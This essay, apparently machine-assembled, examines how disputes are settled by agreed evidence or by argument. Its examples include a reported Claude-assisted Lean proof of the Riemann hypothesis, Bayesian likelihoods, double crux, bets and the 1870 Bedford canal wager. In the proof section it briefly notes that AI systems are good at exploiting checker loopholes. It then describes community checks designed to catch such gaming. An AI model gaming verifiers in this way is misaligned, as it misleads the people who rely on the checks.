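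Expectations can affect even simple perception. In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts. Many people confidently reported seeing an ordinary card, and they needed about four times as long to identify a trick card as a normal one. When they could look for longer, they identified most of the trick cards correctly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later pointed to visual illusions as evidence that beliefs have a limited effect on perception. Two lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and knows they are the same length.

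Popa and Cârlan leave it to philosophers of perception to decide whether John needs concepts and inferences to see the tenth guest. This is fair, because they only have to show that he doesn't need Mary. John certainly needs the concept of a guest, which he learned from other people, but he learned that word as a young child, which is different from hearing an argument tonight.

The dependence of observation on theory matters more for the hope that evidence will be neutral. If Mary counts a neighbour who came to complain about the noise as a guest and John doesn't, they can see the same people and get different totals. They need a description that both accept, such as "person who is in the house at ten o'clock". Tycho and Kepler would both have agreed that the gap between the sun and the horizon was growing, but both their theories predict this, so the sunrise couldn't decide between them.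 They needed an observation that they would describe in the same words but about which their theories made different predictions. One candidate was a small yearly shift in the positions of the nearer stars, which should occur if the earth moves. Tycho looked for the shift and didn't find it. Kepler's side could answer that the stars were too far away for anyone to notice it, and Friedrich Bessel first measured it convincingly in 1838. So neutral evidence can exist even if observation depends on theory, but it can be hard to find.

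### Experts, books and photographs

A witness or an expert can also provide agreed evidence, though the distinction between evidence and argument is then a fine one. Suppose Mary tells John that a well-known hostess called the party the best of the year. Mary is arguing, and John has to decide whether to believe her report and whether the hostess's opinion is a good reason. If they instead agree to let the hostess decide and ask her together, her answer is agreed evidence. Her authority supports the same conclusion in both cases, and Popa and Cârlan leave open whether the difference is worth insisting on.

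Choosing whom to ask before anyone knows the answer seems worth insisting on. When Mary cites the hostess, she already knows what the hostess said, and she could have kept quiet about three others who left early. When she and John choose someone to ask before either of them knows the answer, Mary risks hearing something that contradicts her. The answer then tells John more, even if the hostess uses exactly the same words.

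The hostess's answer also creates a problem for Popa's use of Grice. It has non-natural meaning, since John and Mary must understand her words and take her to be telling them something. If her answer can be agreed evidence, then evidence can't always be a matter of natural meaning. Sometimes it matters only that the words were spoken. If John and Mary disagree about whether the hostess ever praised the party, a recording will settle it, whether or not she meant what she said. But if they ask her whether the party is a success, they rely on her sincerity and her judgment. Her answer is then evidence because of the role they have agreed to give it.

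She might also explain her verdict by saying that people are dancing and nobody has looked at a clock. If John accepts this as a good reason, an argument has convinced him, just as if Mary had made it. If he ignores the explanation and accepts the verdict because he had agreed to, evidence has convinced him. The same answer can convince him in either way, and John may not be sure which it was.

It matters for a similar practical reason whether Mary quotes an authoritative book or opens it with John. Popa notes that an unconvincing quotation can lead people to look at the book itself. This helps because the next sentence may reverse an apparent concession in the quoted one.

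Even Grice's photograph can serve in an argument. Suppose John went home early, and the next morning Mary shows him a picture of a packed living room. The picture does show that the room was full at some moment. But Mary chose the moment and the angle, and she wants him to conclude that it was full all evening. He has to judge whether the picture supports that conclusion, much as he would judge a spoken reason. If they had agreed beforehand that a picture from the hall camera at ten o'clock would settle the matter, and then opened the file together, the same picture would be agreed evidence.

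### Proofs that only a computer can check

A mathematical proof ought to be the clearest example of an argument. Prover leads Skeptic from premises to conclusion in steps small enough to follow. But some proofs have so many steps that no Skeptic could follow them all, and mathematicians accept them anyway.

The first famous case was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any map that needed five colours would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer for more than a thousand hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest such map, so no map needs five colours.

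In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that proofs had traditionally been convincing, open to formalisation, and *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read one through and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly through an experiment with a machine, and that the word "proof" had changed its meaning. He compared them with imaginary Martians who have a mathematical genius called Simon. Simon at first proves his theorems in the usual way. Later he announces some results without a proof that anyone else can follow, and the Martians begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was the same kind of appeal to authority, although we have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians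 have for trusting Simon.

Other philosophers soon objected. In 1980, Paul Teller replied that being surveyable helps people check a proof but isn't part of what makes it a proof, and Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that anyone who does a long sum on paper also relies on the empirical assumption that they haven't made a mistake. These replies are compatible with much of what Tymoczko noticed, because something can be an argument even if it doesn't convince people as an argument. Appel and Haken's proof can be an argument, with premises and valid steps, even though most people who accept the theorem do so because a machine gave a certain result.

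In 1976 a doubter had to trust programs written for this one theorem. People now need to take less on trust because of proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written out in full detail in a special language. One of them, Lean, was introduced in 2013 and spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every proof using the same basic rules of logic, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof.

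In November 2026 this method was applied to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on one straight line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Instead of a conventional paper, he released 17 million lines of Lean, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates is more Lean code than people had ever written. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that it "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

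By chance, mathematicians had just set out what it would take to accept such a thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from eight days earlier, was a response to 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Some readers might think that Lean code guarantees a correct paper. Others might dismiss it, because Lean had recently had a bug that could let a false proof through and AI systems are good at exploiting such loopholes. The post rejects both views and sets out four questions to ask about any AI-written proof. The day after Alpöge's release, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, answered all four in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

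1. *Is the formal statement the right one?* Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
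4. *Is the proof valid?* The exported proof passed Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages.

The question about the statement is the one that a computer can't answer. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something important, warns that anyone can define a complicated statement that has nothing to do with Riemann, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Every checker would pass the proof, so somebody has to read the definition and understand it. Fortunately, Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis is short. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge.

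Together these tests are an evidentiary procedure, and their results are the agreed evidence. Alpöge didn't negotiate the tests with a doubter, as Mary did with John, but the community had published them in advance, and he released his work in a form that let anyone apply them. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, was one of those who applied them. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel also checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations the theorems rest on. A shorter version of 76,000 lines, which a group at Anthropic posted on 25 November, passed six kernels in a five-hour run.

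Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks of the original proof. The results came from the checking programs, so the AI that found the proof was not marking it, and he published his scripts so that others could repeat the work. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, and that a mistake in one version is unlikely to turn up in the others. The Lean and Mathlib communities add that two of the checkers provably never pass an invalid proof, as long as set theory is sound.

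These are good arguments. People who accept the Riemann hypothesis because of the checks have not followed an argument for the hypothesis, but many of them have followed an argument for trusting the checks. That second argument is much shorter, and a person who couldn't read a page of number theory can understand it. So convincing by evidence still requires an argument here, but the argument is about the test rather than the claim, and more people can judge it.

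Most mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades, so the checks can't have convinced many of them that it was true. The checks changed their minds about whether anybody had proved it, which they had doubted or at least not yet accepted. A failed check would not have disproved the hypothesis, since a true statement can have a bad proof. The tests determine whether Alpöge's code is a proof, and the truth of the hypothesis follows only if it is.

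In *How persuaded are you?*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked students and research mathematicians to rate an informal argument that a million sevens in a row appear somewhere in the decimals of π. One mathematician objected that the argument gave no concrete data. Another ignored the argument and commented on how plausible the conclusion was anyway. The paper distinguishes five things that people may be rating when they say how persuaded they are: the data, the conclusion, the link between them, the degree of confidence expressed, and whether an argument of this kind is admissible in the setting. Mathematicians found the conclusion of the Riemann hypothesis plausible long before 2026, but whether a proof of it is admissible depends on the setting. The Lean community accepts a checked proof within a day. According to Business Standard, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars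 for a solution, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

The checks also can't show why the hypothesis is true. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models, and it had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, none of which it proves outright. Readers must still rely on the Lean code for those assumptions. Someone who works through the guide is therefore convinced partly by argument and partly by evidence, and the share of argument will grow as Rubinstein fills the gaps.

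Mathematicians are meanwhile reading a second proposed proof. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft of about 900 pages, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. It has no Lean code to run, so readers have to follow the steps themselves, and they were still working through it after computers had finished checking the 17 million lines.

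## Agreeing on what would settle a dispute

The mathematicians who checked Alpöge's proof could follow a published list of tests. Most people who disagree have no such list and must work out their own test in the middle of an argument. They can do this in six steps:

1. Argue until they can see where they differ.
2. Find a claim on which both their views turn.
3. Say which finding would favour whom.
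4. Define the claim so that they can measure it.
5. Decide who will examine what, and when to stop.
6. Commit to all of this before looking.

### Two arguments that failed usefully

In the dialogue that Popa wrote for Mary and John, they complete the first two steps through two unsuccessful arguments. Mary's argument from the music failed because John rejected her standard for a successful party. John's argument from the nine guests failed because Mary thought he had miscounted, but she did not dispute his standard. They now know that they share a standard and disagree about the count.

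The number of guests is a *crux* for John, which means that he would change his mind about the party if he changed his mind about the number. The music is not a crux for him, because he would not change his mind about the party even if Mary proved that the band was excellent.

### Rules that only one side can lose by

The decision criterion has two halves, one for ten or more guests and one for fewer. In the dialogue, John explicitly accepts the first half, but Mary never says she would give in if there were only nine guests. Popa treats her agreement as implied.

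A criterion is *two-way* if it has both of these halves and *one-way* if it has only one, because then only one party can lose by it. Ophelia's concession about dolphins and proper names was one-way, since only she could lose.

Each person has to supply the half of the criterion that could defeat them. John can promise to concede if there are ten guests, but only Mary can promise to concede if there are nine. Suppose Mary instead promises to call the party a failure if the band is terrible. They then have two one-way criteria about different things. If there are nine guests and the band is good, neither has to concede. If there are ten guests and the band is terrible, both do, and they still disagree, with their positions reversed.

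Sometimes the best test people can find can prove only one side right. If Mary tells John there is a mouse in the kitchen, seeing it will prove her right, but one evening without seeing it won't prove her wrong. This is fair enough as long as John knows that the evening can't prove him right.

### Settling the details first

The claim also has to be one they can check. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, advises people to use numbers and to talk about what they could observe rather than how things feel. In *Double Crux*, CFAR instructor Duncan Sabien retells a story that shows what can otherwise go wrong. CIA analysts in the 1950s all agreed to write in a report that something was a "serious possibility", but their colleague Sherman Kent later found that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

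Making a claim more precise can turn it into a different claim from the one people cared about. "Steve should have said hello by the lift yesterday" is easier to judge than "Steve should be more sociable", but if Steve had a toothache, judging the first may not help settle the second. CFAR therefore has people imagine each possible result and notice whether it would change their minds. If John imagines ten guests asleep on the sofa and still thinks the party is a failure, he should say so before anyone counts them.

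Mary and John must also decide who will do the counting and when to stop. They can count together, divide the rooms between them, or send somebody they both trust. Suppose people come and go so much that each count has a 30% chance of reaching ten, whatever the earlier counts were. If Mary may ask for a recount whenever she is losing, five counts give her an 83% chance of getting a ten at some point (1 − 0.7⁵). John shouldn't agree to that, but he might do so without noticing unless they fix the time of the count beforehand.

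It makes sense to commit before looking because neither of them yet knows which rules will help them. If Mary has already been round the house and found eight friends and two cousins, she knows she needs cousins to count as guests. Before the count, she has no reason to prefer either definition of a guest. They can't foresee every question, as Krabbe's completion problem implies, but they can agree that the host will decide anything they haven't thought of.

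### What a finding is worth to each side

The ten-guest rule leaves no doubt once the guests are counted, but most evidence is weaker. Suppose Mary thinks the probability that the guests are enjoying themselves is 0.8, and John thinks it is 0.2. They agree to check whether most of the guests are still there at midnight.

To know what they could learn from whether most guests stay, Mary and John need two *likelihoods*. A likelihood is the probability of a finding if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose both think there is a 0.9 chance that most guests will stay if they are enjoying themselves, and a 0.1 chance if they aren't. In this model, Mary and John share a criterion if they agree on these two numbers. They can agree on them and still expect different results.

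Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood if true ÷ likelihood if false)

The ratio here is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If most guests stay, Mary's odds go from 4 to 36, and John's from 0.25 to 2.25. As probabilities:

- Mary: 36/37 ≈ 0.97
- John: 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69

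The gap between them has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.28, and John now thinks that the guests are probably enjoying themselves. If most of the guests had gone home, the ratio would have been 1/9. Mary's probability would have fallen to 0.31 and John's to 0.03, so Mary would have been the one to change sides.

Now suppose John believes that the last bus has already gone. He puts the likelihood that the guests will stay at 0.9, whether or not they are enjoying themselves. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and he remains at 0.2 while Mary goes up to 0.97. The gap between them has widened to 0.77, although they have seen the same guests at the same hour and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

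Mary can close most of this gap by showing John a timetable and arguing that bored guests could have left, since the buses run until one o'clock. If he accepts this, his likelihood of seeing the guests still there at a dull party falls to 0.1, and the guests he has already seen raise his probability that the party is fun to 0.69. If he is only half persuaded, perhaps because the timetable may be an old one, this likelihood is 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and his probability reaches 0.31. Her argument changes how much he infers from the guests' presence without adding evidence about whether anyone is having fun.

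Whether evidence or argument convinces John depends partly on which comes first. If Mary shows him the timetable at eleven, he changes his mind when he sees the guests at midnight. If she shows him at half past twelve, he changes it when he hears her argument. Either way, he needs both the guests and the timetable, and he ends up with the same probability.

The ten-guest rule is the extreme case, with likelihoods of 1 and 0. A one-way criterion lies in between. Suppose that if there is a mouse, it shows itself on half of all nights. Seeing it would make both of them certain. A night without a sighting has a likelihood of 0.5 if there is a mouse and 1 if there isn't, so it lowers Mary's probability that there is a mouse only from 0.8 to 0.67. But if the nights are independent, five nights without a sighting lower it to 0.11. They can turn the one-way criterion into a two-way one by agreeing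 in advance that five such nights will count against the mouse, though this will sometimes give the wrong answer.

Sharing likelihoods guarantees that both people's odds change by the same factor. It doesn't guarantee that their probabilities get closer. Take two sceptics who put a claim at 0.01 and 0.10 and then learn of several independent findings, each with a ratio of 9:

| Findings so far | First sceptic | Second sceptic | Gap |
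|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

In every row, the second sceptic's odds are 11 times the first's. After one finding they disagree far more than before, even though they agree completely on what it means. If they had planned to stop there, they might have wrongly concluded that one of them was being stubborn.

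### Persuading people with facts they already know

Mary's timetable was relevant. But people can change a listener's mind without any new facts by reinterpreting a known one, and the new interpretation may be wrong. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) offers an economic theory of this kind of persuasion. In this theory, the persuader proposes a "model", a set of likelihoods for data that everybody can see. Listeners can't think of models themselves. They adopt whichever one they have heard that makes the data most probable, given what they already believed.

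In the main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If one rate governs all five startups, the chance that the next one succeeds is 57%. The persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. That would raise the chance to 80%. In the example, the rate never actually changed. But this exact record is five times as probable under the persuader's story as under a constant rate (8.3% against 1.7%), so the investor believes the story.

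The persuader has an unfair advantage because they saw where the failures stopped before choosing when the change happened. The change could have come at any of four points between the five startups. An investor who thought these equally likely in advance would have to average over all four, and a change at some unknown point makes the record only about 2.3 times as probable as no change does. If she also thought beforehand that such changes were rare, she would keep her original view. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't make this adjustment, and note that experimental economists only recently began to register their hypotheses before collecting data. Requiring the persuader to say which startups will count before knowing how they turned out protects the investor in the same way, because the persuader can then only guess.

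Even these credulous listeners won't believe just anything. Pat thinks that 20% of investment funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year. When a fund has a high return, Pat puts the chance that it is good at 43%, but would need at least 50% to invest. A broker might say that only good funds ever have high returns. Pat rejects this story because it gives a high return only a 20% chance of happening, against 35% on Pat's own view. The most favourable story that Pat will accept is that all good funds and just under 19% of bad ones have high returns. This raises Pat's estimate to 57%, so Pat would invest.

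In general, a model that makes the data unsurprising also gives people little reason to change their minds. Competing persuaders offer models that fit the data better and better, so their audience learns less and less from it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find in a later paper that exchanging interpretations within a group often moves people back toward their original opinions. The result concerns idealised listeners, but it gives a good reason to agree on what a finding would mean before anyone knows what it is.

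### Why Aumann's theorem doesn't help Mary and John

A famous theorem seems to say that reasonable people shouldn't need any of this. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't "agree to disagree" if three assumptions hold:

- They have a *common prior*, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had any private information.
- They both revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
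- Their current probabilities for the claim are *common knowledge*. Each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Their numbers must then be equal. The theorem works because another person's opinion is itself evidence. If Mary learns that John started with the same beliefs she did and has arrived at 0.2, she can infer that he has seen evidence she hasn't. She revises her number, he learns something from the revision, and they can stop only when the numbers match.

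Mary and John don't meet the common prior assumption, because they began at 0.8 and 0.2 without any private information to explain the difference. A common prior also includes the likelihoods, which are how probable each finding is under each hypothesis. Two people who disagree about what a full room at midnight would mean therefore don't have a common prior.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that people who agree have used all their evidence. Suppose Mary and John each toss a fair coin in private, and the claim is that the two coins match. Whatever Mary sees, she puts the probability of a match at one half, and so does John. They can keep telling each other this without learning anything. If they showed each other the coins, they would know the answer. Examining evidence together can therefore be more informative than exchanging opinions about it.

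David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people can start with different priors and still converge in their forecasts of what comes next, provided that they agree on what is possible and see the same endless stream of evidence. The two sceptics in the table were on their way to agreement, but they had to disagree more first. Convergence may also take longer than the people in a dispute can wait.

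### Three thousand arguments on Reddit

Both theorems appear in *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), which studies why shared evidence so often fails to produce agreement. It opens with the US Senate hearing of September 2018, where Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave conflicting testimony. In polls, the share of people unsure whom to believe fell from 42% before the hearing to 22% after it, but the undecided had moved toward both sides. By then, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

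In a second version of the paper, Freeborn and colleagues add a formal result about intermediate beliefs. Suppose a finding bears on a claim only through a belief such as "the source is reliable", and two people agree on how probable the claim is if the source is reliable and if it isn't. Their remaining disagreement about the claim then equals their disagreement about the source multiplied by the difference between those two probabilities. For example, suppose they agree that the claim has a probability of 0.9 if the source is reliable and 0.3 if it isn't. If one person puts the probability that the source is reliable at 0.97 and the other puts it at 0.69, they will differ on the claim by 0.28 × 0.6, or about 0.17.

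This much is correct, but the paper then falsely claims that narrowing the gap in people's initial views of the source guarantees a proportional narrowing of their final disagreement. With a ratio of 9, initial views of 0.8 and 0.2 end up 0.28 apart, while the closer views of 0.10 and 0.01 end up 0.42 apart. The final gap does shrink, though not in proportion, if one person's initial view stays the same and the other's moves towards it.

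The model also can't explain how viewers responded to the hearing. People who share the likelihoods all move in the same direction, so the testimony could not have moved some viewers towards Ford and others towards Kavanaugh. To split this way, viewers must disagree about what the testimony would look like if Ford was telling the truth, much as John and Mary disagreed about the buses. Richer models, with more background beliefs, allow this.

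Freeborn and colleagues predict from the model that people should be more persuasive when they first accept something their opponent believes. They tested this on 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful reply a "delta". The researchers cut off each discussion at a random point and had Llama 3, a language model, forecast whether a delta would follow. They also used a language model to label which of ten strategies each reply used, such as conceding a point or citing evidence. Logistic regression, which relates the odds of an outcome to several factors, then showed which strategies were associated with success.

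Conceding a point had the largest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Deflecting had the most negative coefficient (−0.48), followed by challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and using logic and evidence (−0.16). The other five strategies, including appeals to emotion and to the writer's own credibility, made no clear difference. In one discussion, a poster argued that a well-paid, unpleasant job was better than a fun job with low pay. A reply that began with "The problem with that line of thinking" failed. Another reply earned a delta after conceding that the poster was right up to a certain income and arguing that loving one's work mattered more beyond that point.

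These are correlations, and factors other than the strategy could explain them. Conceding may be common in long, careful replies, or on topics where people change their minds easily, and the study doesn't control for length, topic or a reply's place in the discussion. It may also be easier to concede something to a poster who is already wavering. Freeborn and colleagues argue that if politeness explained the pattern, appeals to credibility should have worked too, but citing one's own expertise isn't especially polite. The labels may also be unreliable, since a person reviewed only 200 of them, and "logic and evidence" may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. Llama's forecasts were a weak benchmark, since even after adjustment they scored slightly worse than the study's simple reference forecast.

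The link to the formal model is even weaker. When a challenger concedes a point, the challenger's view moves closer to the poster's, but this doesn't affect how the poster should respond to evidence, which depends only on the poster's own beliefs. Freeborn and colleagues also suggest that a concession might make the poster trust the challenger more, but that explanation doesn't depend on the theorem. None of the ten labels records whether the two people ever agreed on what would settle the question.

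Researchers can find out more by choosing the persuasion strategy themselves. *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) describes an experiment in *Science* in which researchers varied the AI model and its strategy, and measured the effect on the political attitudes of adults in the UK.

### Double crux, bets and adversarial collaboration

People have turned parts of the six steps into methods with names. Three of the best known differ mainly in what they fix before anyone looks:

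| Method | What the parties fix in advance | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Double crux | A claim on which both views turn, and what each result would imply | Who will check the claim, how and by when |
| Bet with resolution rules | The event, the source that will decide it, the deadline and the stakes | Whether the loser should change their mind |
| Adversarial collaboration | The experiment, the predictions, how each side would read an unwelcome result, who controls the data, and the deadlines | How far each side should move |

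In *double crux*, a method from CFAR, two people who disagree about a claim A look for a claim B that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. In CFAR's example, A is that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The supporter would give up A if B turned out to be false, and the opponent would accept A if B turned out to be true. Each person names the finding that would change their own mind, so either answer about B would settle their dispute.

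CFAR suggests that both people list their cruxes separately before comparing them. Someone who can't say why they favour uniforms can try describing how a school would improve with them, which often reveals what they are relying on. If B is still too vague to check, the two look for a double crux for B, and so on until they reach something they could research. Sabien thinks they have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, even if nobody ever checks B. He admits that nobody has formally studied the method, and that people sometimes check a crux and find that their opinion hasn't moved.

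*Contra double crux* (Lewis, 2017) objects that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. The likelihood model shows why this might be so. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a claim and has five independent reasons for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their odds are then 243 to 1. If they lose any one reason, the odds are still 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.99, so none of the five is a crux, although all of them matter. Lewis adds that a claim may be a crux for only one of the two people, and that they may disagree about how strong a consideration is rather than which side it supports. These problems are serious for a debate about whether God exists, but less so for colleagues who want the same thing and disagree about one fact.

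A *bet* needs less agreement. If Mary puts a claim at 0.8 and John puts it at 0.2, they can stake £10 each at even odds, and both will expect to gain £6. The loser will have a reason to dispute the result, so the rules should name the event, the date and the source they will use to settle the bet, and say what happens if the source disappears or the party is called off.

But a bet only determines who pays. Suppose Mary and John bet on whether most guests will still be there at midnight. John still thinks the last bus has gone, so he gives a probability of 0.9 that they will. Mary gives 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), because she thinks most guests would probably leave if they were bored. At a price between the two, John will bet that they stay, even though he thinks they are bored. If they do stay, he wins the money, but Mary feels she was right that they were enjoying themselves. To learn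 anything from the bet about the guests' enjoyment, Mary and John would first have to agree on how likely most guests are to stay if they are enjoying themselves, and how likely if they are bored.

*Adversarial collaboration* settles the most in advance. Scientists who disagree design a study together instead of attacking each other's papers. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol based on one of their own disputes. The dispute concerned Linda, an imaginary woman described as outspoken and concerned with social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought that people were judging by how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Hertwig thought that some had misread "and", taking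 "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group.

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to ask how many of 100 people like Linda would fit various descriptions. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought would remove the ambiguity and therefore the error. Kahneman predicted that the error would remain. Both predicted that it would disappear with the wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". So only the "and are" wording could favour one of them over the other, and they knew this before Barbara Mellers, their arbiter, collected any data.

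Under the resulting protocol, each side names results that would change its mind "at least to some extent". Each side also says beforehand how it would interpret results it doesn't expect, and the arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it later. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. The protocol sets deadlines because delay "is likely to breed discord".

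Under the protocol, both sides also agree in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. People who dislike a result tend to find flaws in a design they had approved, so each side may propose one further experiment. This rule is sensible, but it weakens the commitment because a losing side knows from the start that it will get another try. Kahneman and Hertwig ran three experiments together and still disagreed about what the results meant.

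## What happens when opponents agree on a test

Kahneman and Hertwig at least agreed on what they had found. Other opponents never agree on a test, or they agree on one, run it and reject the result. Still others accept the result but keep their original claim.

### A bet on the shape of a canal

In January 1870 John Hampden, an Englishman who believed on biblical grounds that the earth was flat, offered to bet up to £500 that nobody could show him a curved railway, river, canal or lake. Alfred Russel Wallace, a former surveyor who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, asked the geologist Charles Lyell whether to accept. Lyell told him to accept, saying that a plain demonstration might stop these foolish people. Each man deposited £500 with John Henry Walsh, the editor of the sporting weekly *The Field*.

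They chose a straight six-mile stretch of the Old Bedford River, an artificial waterway in the flat east of England. Wallace put a telescope on one bridge, a black band on the other, and a disc on a pole halfway between them, all at the same height above the water. If the water was flat, the disc would be in line with the band. On a globe with a radius of 3,959 miles, the disc would stand above that line:

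rise at the midpoint = 6² ÷ (8 × 3,959) miles ≈ 6 feet

Wallace expected to see a rise of just over five feet, because air bends light slightly towards the ground, which reduces the apparent rise by nearly a foot. The test could have gone against either man.

On 5 March the disc appeared well above the band. Hampden did not look through the telescope and relied on his referee, a printer called William Carpenter, who turned out to be a flat-earther too. The referees also used a levelled telescope with a cross-hair. Through it, the disc appeared below the cross-hair, and the band on the far bridge appeared below the disc by about the same distance. Carpenter announced that this equal spacing put the three marks in a straight line, and that the water was therefore flat.

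He was wrong, because on flat water both marks would have been on the cross-hair. The surface of a globe falls away by about 8 inches times the square of the distance in miles, which is 6 feet at three miles and 24 feet at six. A mark that has dropped four times as far but is twice as far away looks twice as low, so the steps should look equal on a globe.

Wallace's referee disagreed with Carpenter, and Walsh, as umpire, awarded Wallace the money. Hampden then spent years abusing Wallace in pamphlets and letters, and went to prison for libel. He also sued Walsh for his stake and won in 1876, because English law did not enforce bets and he had asked for the money back before Walsh paid it out. Wallace ended up hundreds of pounds poorer.

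As far as anyone knows, nobody changed their mind. Carpenter and the other referee had seen the same marks but disagreed about what they meant, and the second telescope gave them a new view to argue about. The stakes probably made matters worse, since Hampden could not admit he was wrong without also giving up £500.

### The midnight sun

A century and a half later, another attempt to settle the question went somewhat better. Most flat-earthers use a map with the North Pole at the centre and Antarctica as a wall of ice around the rim. In their model, the sun circles above the disc, so nobody at the rim should see it for 24 hours straight, and many flat-earthers denied that anybody ever had. On a tilted globe, the sun must stay up all day near the South Pole in December.

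Will Duffy, a pastor from Colorado, therefore invited well-known flat-earthers and some of their opponents to Antarctica to look. He called the trip The Final Experiment. In December 2024 the group camped at Union Glacier and filmed the sun circling the sky without setting.

Jeran Campanella, who had made flat-earth videos for years, said on camera that he had been wrong about the midnight sun and that the usual flat map no longer worked. He did not say there that the earth was a globe. Austin Whitsitt, another flat-earther, also accepted what he had seen, but called it a single data point that neither refuted a flat earth nor proved a round one.

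Both men accepted the result but kept some distance from Duffy's conclusion. This was less evasive than it may seem. Flat-earthers had said that there was no midnight sun in the south, so seeing one would commit them to giving up that claim, and perhaps the map. But they had not all agreed that seeing it would show that the earth is a globe. Someone can give up the map and still believe the earth is flat, but they then need to offer another map that fits the sun's path, and nobody has produced one.

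Many flat-earthers who had stayed at home rejected the result itself. As Campanella had predicted, they said that the film was fake or that he had sold out. They had no independent evidence of a fake, and they distrusted the film mainly because it showed a midnight sun.

### Judging a test by its result

Scientists can get caught in the same circle. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars, which should ring slightly when a wave passes. He kept some in Maryland and one near Chicago, and looked for moments when the bars at both sites rang at the same time. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. Weber could say their detectors were not good enough, and they could say he had mistaken noise for a signal.

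Harry Collins, a sociologist who interviewed the physicists in the 1970s, called this the *experimenters' regress*. To know whether a detector works, people have to know whether it gives the right result. The right result depends on whether there are waves to detect, which they need a working detector to find out. By 1975 hardly anyone believed Weber. Collins argued that the experiments alone could not have caused this, and that one critic's forceful campaign was much of the reason. He and Trevor Pinch later described a similar circle in Louis Pasteur's dispute with Félix Pouchet over whether life can arise from dead matter.

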